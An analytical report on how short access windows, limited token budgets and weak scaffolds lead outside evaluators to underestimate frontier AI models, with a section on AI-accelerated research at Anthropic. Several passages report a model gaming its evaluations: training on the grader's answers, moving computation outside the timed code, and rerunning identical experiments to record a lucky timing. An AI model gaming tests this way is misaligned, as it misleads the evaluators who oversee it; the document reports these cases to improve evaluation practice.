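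METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week for o1‑preview and GPT‑4.5 to three weeks for GPT‑5, then fell to two weeks for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. If METR kept its access to GPT‑5 until release, it had the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models did not grow similarly. UK AISI had at most a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three.

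Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second checkpoint two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a weak all-clear, but it meant the model was released without Apollo's judgment.

There is less evidence on access periods for later models. Chen's latest entry is for GPT‑5.5. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI reports that UK AISI tested the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and that Apollo Research tested it for deliberate underperformance. METR has had broader access to some companies' internal models since March 2026, so a prerelease window is no longer the only form of access.

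### What a short window leaves out

When testing time is short, long tasks are the first to be cut. Outside testers gave an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with those four, test them and implement them. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it evaluated its own ideas poorly and tested them too little, and partly because it ran out of time.

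Anthropic describes the model as "severely time constrained" in these research tests. The experiments took so long to run that the model could perform only a limited number of them, and Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. This constraint is separate from the length of the testers' access, but a short access period makes it worse because testers may have time to run a multi-day task only once.

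The outside hacking tests of Mythos Preview had a different limit, on the number of tokens the model could use. An early snapshot was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of an operational technology environment, the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so Anthropic also treats these results as a lower bound. In both sets of tests, the early checkpoint and limited budget probably lowered the scores, and the results don't show how well a later version would do with a larger budget.

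A short testing period also limits the number of repeat runs. If a model succeeds on a task half the time, five runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and 100 runs reduce that to 5. Testers can run many attempts in parallel if the developer gives them enough computing power, but they can't parallelize work that depends on earlier results, such as reading a failed attempt, finding the fault and trying again.

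METR's experience with o1 shows how much elicitation work a model can need. The model's scores rose significantly after METR tailored the scaffold to it, but most of the remaining failures still looked spurious. METR also had no information about the tool-use formats that OpenAI had used in training. More time would have helped, and so would a short description of those formats.

Reading transcripts takes many hours of skilled work. Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of them for the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, and the whole assessment took many hundreds of hours of their time. An outside group would need 21 people working full time to fit 500 hours into three eight-hour days. Without this work, scores can be too high as well as too low. In one test, Mythos Preview found the answers the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on them. In another, it moved the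 computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic found both tricks by checking the transcripts, and it removed the affected runs.

OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT‑5.5. SecureBio reported that the model beat every human expert score on fixed biology questions, but called its strong results on longer, agentic tasks less conclusive. A short testing window could explain this difference, because long tasks take more time to repeat than questions do. There could be other reasons, such as a smaller number of agentic tasks.

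*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers given three weeks or less usually can't design new evaluations, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests, and can often find only the obvious problems. By this standard, every period with a stated length in the table is short. The paper assumes a fixed number of staff. A larger team might get more done in the same period, but it would still have to wait for long tasks to finish.

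### Longer windows and older checkpoints

Testers who are given more time have to start earlier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the one the company deploys. A longer testing window therefore narrows the elicitation gap but can widen the timing gap. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model until testing ends, but that delays the release.

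The trade looks worthwhile in most cases. Anthropic's models have recently improved at a rate of 29 AECI points a year, or about 2.2 points every four weeks, though the last weeks of a particular training run could bring more or less. By comparison, METR saw a significant gain on o1 from changing only the scaffold. The two gains are on different scales, so this is a rough judgment. It would be wrong for a model whose main improvement came at the very end of training.

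Developers also have a good reason to give outside testers early checkpoints. If they find a dangerous ability in an unfinished model, the company can still change the training, prepare safeguards or restrict the release. It would have far fewer options the day before launch. The early snapshot of Mythos Preview had already completed the corporate network attack, so waiting to test the final version would have delayed that warning. Early results matter particularly for internal use, because employees may already be working with the unfinished model.

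The developers also reply that their own teams test for much longer than outsiders do. This is true of Anthropic, which tested Mythos Preview continuously during post-training. Internal teams also know how the company trained the model and can design their tests accordingly. But they can be under pressure to meet a release date too. During the evaluation of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It didn't think this posed a significant risk, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

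A sensible compromise is to let outside evaluators do the slow work of building the scaffold, running the long tasks and reading the transcripts on an early checkpoint. They would then need only a few days to repeat a small part of the testing on the final checkpoint and see whether the scores had changed. The GPT‑5 schedule left room for something like this. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model.

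## How internal tooling raises performance, and what tests miss

Testing the final checkpoint closes the timing gap but can leave the elicitation gap open. How much this matters depends on the task. In hacking tests, a larger token budget let the best models finish tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, up from 2. But on programming tasks, models did no better with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools than with an outside evaluator's general-purpose scaffolds.

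### What employees' tools add

Access to the company's code and systems lets a model test an answer instead of guessing. In an example from Anthropic's own use of Claude models, an employee asked whether Anthropic's API rejects two user messages in a row. The model said no, then reversed itself because it recalled outdated documentation. When the employee told it to check, it sent a test message and found that the API accepts them. The model could have run this test at the start, so the employee's instruction mattered as much as the tool.

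*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three open-weight models, which had roughly twice the odds of solving a programming task when they tested the code after their last edit. The comparison held the scaffold, programming language and run length constant, but runs that end with a test may be better in other ways too.

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and a longer context helps with large jobs. A job that involves hundreds of files can easily exceed a context of 200,000 tokens, and the model can then no longer use the files and error messages it read first. Some newer models have a context of a million tokens. When even that is too small, a scaffold can use compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary.

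Persistent memory lets a model keep notes from one session to the next, so it doesn't have to rediscover what it has already learned. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automatic process built a coding harness from a minimal start. On a benchmark of real software faults, long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, better tools added 3.3, and the software between the model and its tools added 2.2. The new written instructions on their own lowered the score by 2.3 points. Memory probably matters more in a project that lasts for months than in a benchmark of separate tasks.

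Several agents can divide a job or try different approaches at the same time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% as a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The team's failure rate was about 17% lower than the single agent's.

Employees with a helpful-only version also get fewer refusals. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards in place unless otherwise noted in the system card, so the results may understate what a helpful-only version can do.

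Finally, a company's tools improve as people use them. If the model keeps failing to run the tests, someone can add a line to the shared instructions and fix the problem for everyone. An outside tester with three weeks doesn't have hundreds of colleagues reporting such problems. This has limits, though. Anthropic had several full-time employees work for months on its models' strange choices and wrong answers, and it doesn't believe better elicitation would generally resolve them.

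### The value of repeated attempts

Employees can also simply try again. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts at a task, an employee who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). A tester who makes five attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90) and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

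At a 2% success rate, a hundred attempts contain two successes on average, and the employee still has to find them. Automatic tests can pick them out if the task is to repair a program, but when the task is planning a research project, someone has to read and judge all hundred plans.

The formula also overstates the benefit when the 2% is an average over tasks with different success rates. Suppose the model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. With a hundred attempts at each task, it will solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall.

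*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by UK AISI, compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. With the ten shorter runs, the average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench (command-line tasks). It rose by only about 3 points on both FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming).

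Newer models generally gained less. On FrontierMath, GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Splitting a fixed budget leaves each attempt with fewer tokens, and these models could make good use of a long attempt. Employees with a large enough budget don't face this trade-off, because they can make many long attempts.

The same study measured how much reliable feedback helps. Models could revise and resubmit their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which added 25 points when they were told whether each submission was correct and 9 points when they weren't. People asking real factual questions rarely have such feedback, but programmers get it whenever they run their tests.

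### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) shows how far a developer can take this approach. It presents a proof about the equations of fluid motion, which a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found in 88 hours. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the speed in a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time.

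OpenAI began training the underlying model on 28 August and launched the agents on 1 September. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Afterwards, GPT‑6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

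If the number of agents stayed constant, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. The largest budget for a single attempt in McFadyen and colleagues' study was 100 million tokens, less than a thousandth as much, and that included the text the model read as well as the text it wrote. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

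The tooling explains only part of the result. The agents ran on "an advanced model not available to the public", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and OpenAI describes this model as significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra. Staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run, so no single checkpoint produced the result. OpenAI's announcement includes no run that changes only the model or only the number of agents, so readers can't separate their effects.

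Still, the model would almost certainly have failed a standard test with one agent and a few million tokens. OpenAI started the project as an evaluation of its new model, so developers can test at this scale. But at millions of dollars per problem, they are unlikely to do so for every dangerous ability.

### One model in two scaffolds

Anthropic has published a smaller but cleaner comparison, in which only the scaffold changes. The model rewrites a kernel, a small program that performs a calculation on a graphics chip, to make it faster, and is scored on the best speedup it achieves. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with 1 hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours.

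A dash means that Anthropic's table has no score for that combination.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | – |

Opus 4.6 scored just below the 8-hour mark with the standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour mark with the experimental one. A company that relied on the standard result would have concluded that the model couldn't do a day's work on this task, when it could do more than a week's work.

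The change of scaffold multiplied Opus 4.6's score by 2.2, while replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in the standard scaffold multiplied it by 2.1. On this task, better tooling raised the score about as much as moving to a far more capable model did. Opus 4.6 with the better tooling scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview without it.

This is only one task, and the scores are the best from several runs, which makes them sensitive to luck. In the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 252 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored only 190, although Opus 4.6 is the stronger model overall. Either Opus 4.6's runs were unlucky or the standard scaffold suited it badly. If the baseline is 252 instead of 190, the experimental scaffold's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's table also doesn't describe the experimental scaffold, so readers can't tell which part of it helped.

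Timing tests also have weaknesses. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) warns that an agent can produce a kernel that looks fast in an isolated test but breaks or slows down in real use. During one optimization job, Mythos Preview inflated its result by running about 160 extra experiments, mostly with identical code, to try for a lucky reading. It recorded a new best of 7.473 microseconds when the typical time was about 7.58. The 1.4% gain is far too small to explain a doubling, and Anthropic's staff checked all the top-scoring runs by hand.

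The kernel test didn't affect Anthropic's decisions about Mythos Preview. Recent models had passed nearly all the thresholds in this set of tests, so the company no longer treated the scores as evidence that a model lacked dangerous research abilities.

### Faults in the harness

Tests can also miss an ability because the testing software is broken. While evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its harness limited every model to a context of 200,000 tokens, even models that could use a million. The company repeated the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. The new results didn't change its earlier conclusions about risk. Its table shows only the corrected scores, so readers can't see how much the fault affected them.

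Such a fault is easy to overlook because the model still does the task and gets a plausible score. Anthropic also found that its software had failed some successful attempts at Cybench, the public hacking benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds gave agents a different version of a programming tool than the grader used, which spoiled 13 runs. Employees are more likely to notice these problems, because someone whose working program is rejected will complain.

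### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows how much the average score rose compared with the typical budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
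| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%, so a tester who stops at 1 million would miss that improvement. On HealthBench, however, even 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

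The effect is largest in hacking tests. AISI estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

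*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the AI security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. An increase like this could move a model past a safety threshold without any change in its weights.

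With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per test run on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550. Very long tasks cost more and take more time, but for tasks like these, cost is not a good reason for a frontier developer to set a small token limit.

Even the larger budgets may be too small. All ten models that attempted AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as was Mythos Preview at the limit in the outside tests described earlier. Newer models also benefit more from larger budgets. AISI found that hacking ability appeared to grow about 60% faster over the past year when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Tests with small budgets therefore underestimate the newest models most, and employees get those models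 first.

A larger budget doesn't help on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it raised success on offensive hacking tasks but didn't meaningfully improve results on a defensive benchmark. An attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but a defender who misreads the evidence may get no sign of the mistake. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found diminishing returns from both time and money. Extending the time from 60 to 90 minutes helped less than extending it from 30 to 60. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, so a model that keeps working may be stuck.

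### Developers' coding tools against an evaluator's scaffolds

Early research suggested that tools and scaffolds could greatly improve a model's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published work on tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. For most of these techniques, they estimated that achieving the same improvement through training would take more than 5 times as much computation, and for some, more than 20 times. They ran no new experiments, and many of the techniques later became part of ordinary post-training.

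METR (2024) measured the effects of post-training and scaffolding separately. On 195 tasks, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT‑4's success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR's improvements to the scaffold raised it further to 38%, but the second gain wasn't statistically significant. Scaffolding may help less once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work, though it could matter more for an unfinished checkpoint.

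METR (2026) made the most direct test of whether a developer's tooling beats an evaluator's. It compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT‑5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the model takes one.

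METR found no significant difference between the developer's tool and its own scaffold for either model. It resampled the results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence there leans slightly towards METR's scaffold. The budgets were 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT‑5. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more, but quadrupling its budget barely changed the result.

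The transcripts suggest one reason the specialised tools had no advantage. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check the work as it proceeds, and nobody did this in METR's tasks. GPT‑5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. An employee could have told it to try another approach. METR's test may therefore underestimate how much these tools help employees.

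The test could also have missed a moderate difference. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. That leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise scores. METR also thought that GPT‑5‑Codex might do much better in Codex than GPT‑5 did, although it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. Even a doubling would be a substantial gain. But METR's earlier trials with other models had found no major improvement either.

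Newer models give a similar result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT‑5.6 and two open-weight models on 58 series of coding requests. The baseline was mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. None of three fuller harnesses, including Codex, raised any model's success rate above the baseline, and the differences ranged from zero to a loss of 29.3 points.

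Other comparisons have found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring in which the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, by up to 11 to 15 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, predicting that the choice of scaffold would affect frontier models less than weaker ones. The largest difference for a single model was 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026).

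These findings are compatible if scaffolds matter less as models improve. In the scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT‑4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of programming tasks, depending on the harness. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%. A poor scaffold can still hurt a good model, as the losses in *BOBA* show, so a scaffold that far outperforms another may still not outperform a competent evaluator's.

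Specialised tools can help on specialised tasks. In *AgentXploit* (2026), a scaffold built for finding security flaws succeeded on 59.3% of tasks, against 46.3% for Codex with a matching token budget. Scaffolds also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Under a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses many tokens could make a capable model look weak.

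### Where the gap is large, small or unmeasured

The gap is likely to be large when a task takes a long time, a computer can check the answer, and the test allows far fewer tokens than employees can use. Hacking meets all three conditions, as do many mathematical proofs. This is worrying because hacking is one of the main dangers safety evaluations are supposed to detect.

For most programming tasks that take a person a few hours, the gap is probably small if the tester uses a sound scaffold and allows several million tokens. Results on longer software projects may be closer to those for hacking. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't make. The same work would have taken an engineer weeks.

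Nobody has published a good measurement of much of what employees do with AI models. Benchmark tasks usually start without earlier work or context, so they can't measure the value of months of notes, familiarity with a company's code, or instructions that colleagues have refined. Some dangerous abilities have also received little attention. McFadyen and colleagues' seven benchmarks include medical conversations and expert questions, but none tests whether a model can plan laboratory work over many steps.

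The newest private scaffolds have had almost no public testing. METR's comparison used the public versions of Claude Code and Codex from early 2026, with models from 2025. OpenAI's system of 10,000 agents has produced remarkable proofs, but no comparison with a simpler set-up has been published. Academic papers often omit even basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. Opus 4.6's two kernel scores are a rare case of a developer publishing results for one checkpoint in two of its own scaffolds.

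## What employees' use shows about capability

By spring 2026, Anthropic had almost no tests left that could show a new model was unable to do AI research. It therefore judged Claude Mythos Preview mainly by what employees saw when they used the model in their daily work. That experience covers long, loosely defined tasks that benchmarks leave out, but it is subjective, and outsiders can check little of it.

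### A model that passes nearly every test

Under the safety policy that Anthropic had in April 2026, a model could cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, and Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. Only acceleration that comes from AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips.

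For earlier models, Anthropic used a set of research tasks to rule this out. If a model couldn't do a day's work on a well-defined problem, it was very unlikely to replace the people who do such work for a living. The tasks can rule this out only while models fail them. Mythos Preview sped up the training of a language model by a factor of 52 on average, and Anthropic equates a factor of 4 with four to eight hours of human work. It passed the eight-hour mark on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that have one. On the third, it passed 77.2% of the complex tests for a new compiler, below the 90% mark.

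Such results can still show that one model is better than another, but not that either is safely below the threshold. AECI, Anthropic's combined index, has a similar weakness. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has wide error bars.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic considers the decision informed but grants that its basis is hard to show to anyone else, given how well the model does on tasks that are easy to check.

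### Eighteen answers and a list of mistakes

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Respondents reported weaknesses including managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, checking its own work and following instructions.

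Eighteen is a very small sample. If Anthropic had picked the 18 at random from its technical staff, the true share who saw the model as a replacement could be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. The majority answer also counts for less here than in most surveys, because the one person who said yes may have built a better set-up than the other 17 and seen more of what the model can do. That person may also have misread the question. The four answers about scaffold work are in effect guesses about the elicitation gap, because three months of better tooling would not change the weights.

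Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with its previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings. But if a company holds them only with people who gave alarming answers, they can lower the number of alarming answers but not raise it.

Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, an employee asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to another kind of chip. The employee found four factual errors in it, asked twice for fact-checking, and still found errors afterwards. The model had invented a function. It also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. Anthropic chose examples that were easy to share, and they come from several snapshots of the model, so they don't show how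 common such mistakes were in the final version.

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff said that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out. Anthropic notes that it looked mainly at positive claims, which biases the result. A search for contributions that staff had overlooked might have made the model look more capable.

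METR had already criticized this kind of evidence in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

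METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the February report alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6 was released, namely METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating an important field. The second kind of evidence exists only for models the public can use, because outsiders couldn't make such reports about a model that stays inside the company.

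METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes Anthropic was expected to make to its text. The review notes that the case relied substantially on material the public can't see, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey.

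### Why fourfold productivity need not double progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. A geometric mean averages multipliers, so answers of 2 and 8 give 4. Anthropic still estimated that the overall effect on the pace of progress was less than a doubling.

The fourfold figure may be too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates the real speedup at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

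A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but such experiments are getting harder to run. METR found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025 it started a second experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the people who benefit most were probably missing from the data. Lower pay may also have changed who signed up. Task times were hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once.

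Suppose staff really are four times as productive. A researcher might spend three days writing code and then wait two days for an experiment. Writing the code four times as fast cuts the cycle from five days to 2.75, which allows about 1.8 times as many experiments. The company may not have enough chips to run the extra experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a simple model of the whole company. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. In the model, a developer's progress is growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth rate of training computation and a the growth rate from better algorithms, so that total growth is a + c. Doubling the total while c stays the same requires better algorithms to contribute

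2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. Cotra puts this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to c being between half of a and equal to a.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when the computing power stays fixed. Researchers who work s times as fast then speed up overall progress by

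(a√s + c) ÷ (a + c)

With s = 4, algorithms improve twice as fast, but total progress is only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The table shows the results of the same formula for other figures.

| Speedup of researchers' work | Origin of the figure | Overall progress, relative to before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.1–1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview | 1.5–1.7 |
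| 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 2.2–2.6 |
| 40 | Anthropic's rough estimate of what a doubling needs | 3.7–4.5 |

These results don't account for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speedup from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that, after several months of faster progress, a doubling now requires researchers to do everything about 10 times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking. Giving each researcher ten assistants would achieve much less.

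Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about the last row of the table. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would need an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed. Redwood Research objects that if researchers worked 40 times as fast, progress would far more than double. The objection follows from the formula, but only because the formula gives labour and experiments equal weight. A 40-fold speedup would produce just a doubling if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The dispute is therefore about how much progress depends on people's work and how much on computing power, which nobody has measured well. On either view, a fourfold speedup is too small to produce a doubling.

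### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. When Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview, it drew one line through the AECI scores of its earlier models and another through those of its recent ones. The recent models' line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model was used to divide the two groups.

Anthropic gave several reasons for not treating this as a sign that AI had doubled the pace. It interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from the models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public. The measure also lags, because a steeper slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would show up only in its successors.

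To study the successors, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on headcount, AI use, pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

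METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's chief executive was also calling on the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could please investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred.

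METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the combined trend is probably a poorer guide to Anthropic's models. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

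Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If a company's pace doubles and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate.

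New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes a year of them. Their arrival therefore can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025, although some later method could.

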